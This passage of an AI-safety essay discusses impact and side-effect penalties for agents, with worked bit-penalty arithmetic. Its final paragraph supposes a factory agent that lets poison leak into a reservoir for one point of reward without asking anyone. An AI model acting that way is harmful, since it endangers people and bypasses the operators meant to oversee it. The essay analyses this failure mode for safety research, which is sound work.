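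Naiff and Goel agree that impact has to derive from values, but argue that it may be easier to learn than the values themselves. Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was good, but both would have called it a major event. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, a designer can use the highest estimate. If one person rates felling a tree at 0.2 and another at 0.9, the agent uses 0.9. This makes the agent more cautious than some people would like, but it takes everyone's concerns into account.

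### A cautious default

Defenders of a value-neutral penalty can accept many of its false alarms, because the penalty only has to be a default that the task reward can override. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) supports this view with a formal model of an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent should keep its ability to complete a wide range of objectives, because it does not yet know what people value.

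If an agent loses one point for every million bits of K(b|s), it loses 4 points for deleting a unique piece of malware of 4 million bits. A security agent that earns 50 points for removing malware will still delete it, but an agent that is only sorting photographs will leave it alone, which is usually the right choice for a program that does not know what the file is. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could also prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. Arbital similarly proposes using an impact measure to decide which parts of a plan to show to human operators.

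Even when the default works, it can discourage beneficial changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job. The agent should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. If people find out, they can correct this by adding carbon dioxide removal to the task.

Overriding the penalty cannot correct damage that the measure misses. At one point per million bits, the penalty for poisoning the reservoir is 0.00005 points, so a factory agent will let the poison leak if doing so gains it a single point. It will not ask anyone first, because the penalty is too small to prompt a question. The designer would have to make the penalty 20,000 times heavier to cancel that one point. The penalty for moving a roomful of furniture would then be 6.6 points, so the agent would still rather poison the reservoir than move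 the furniture.
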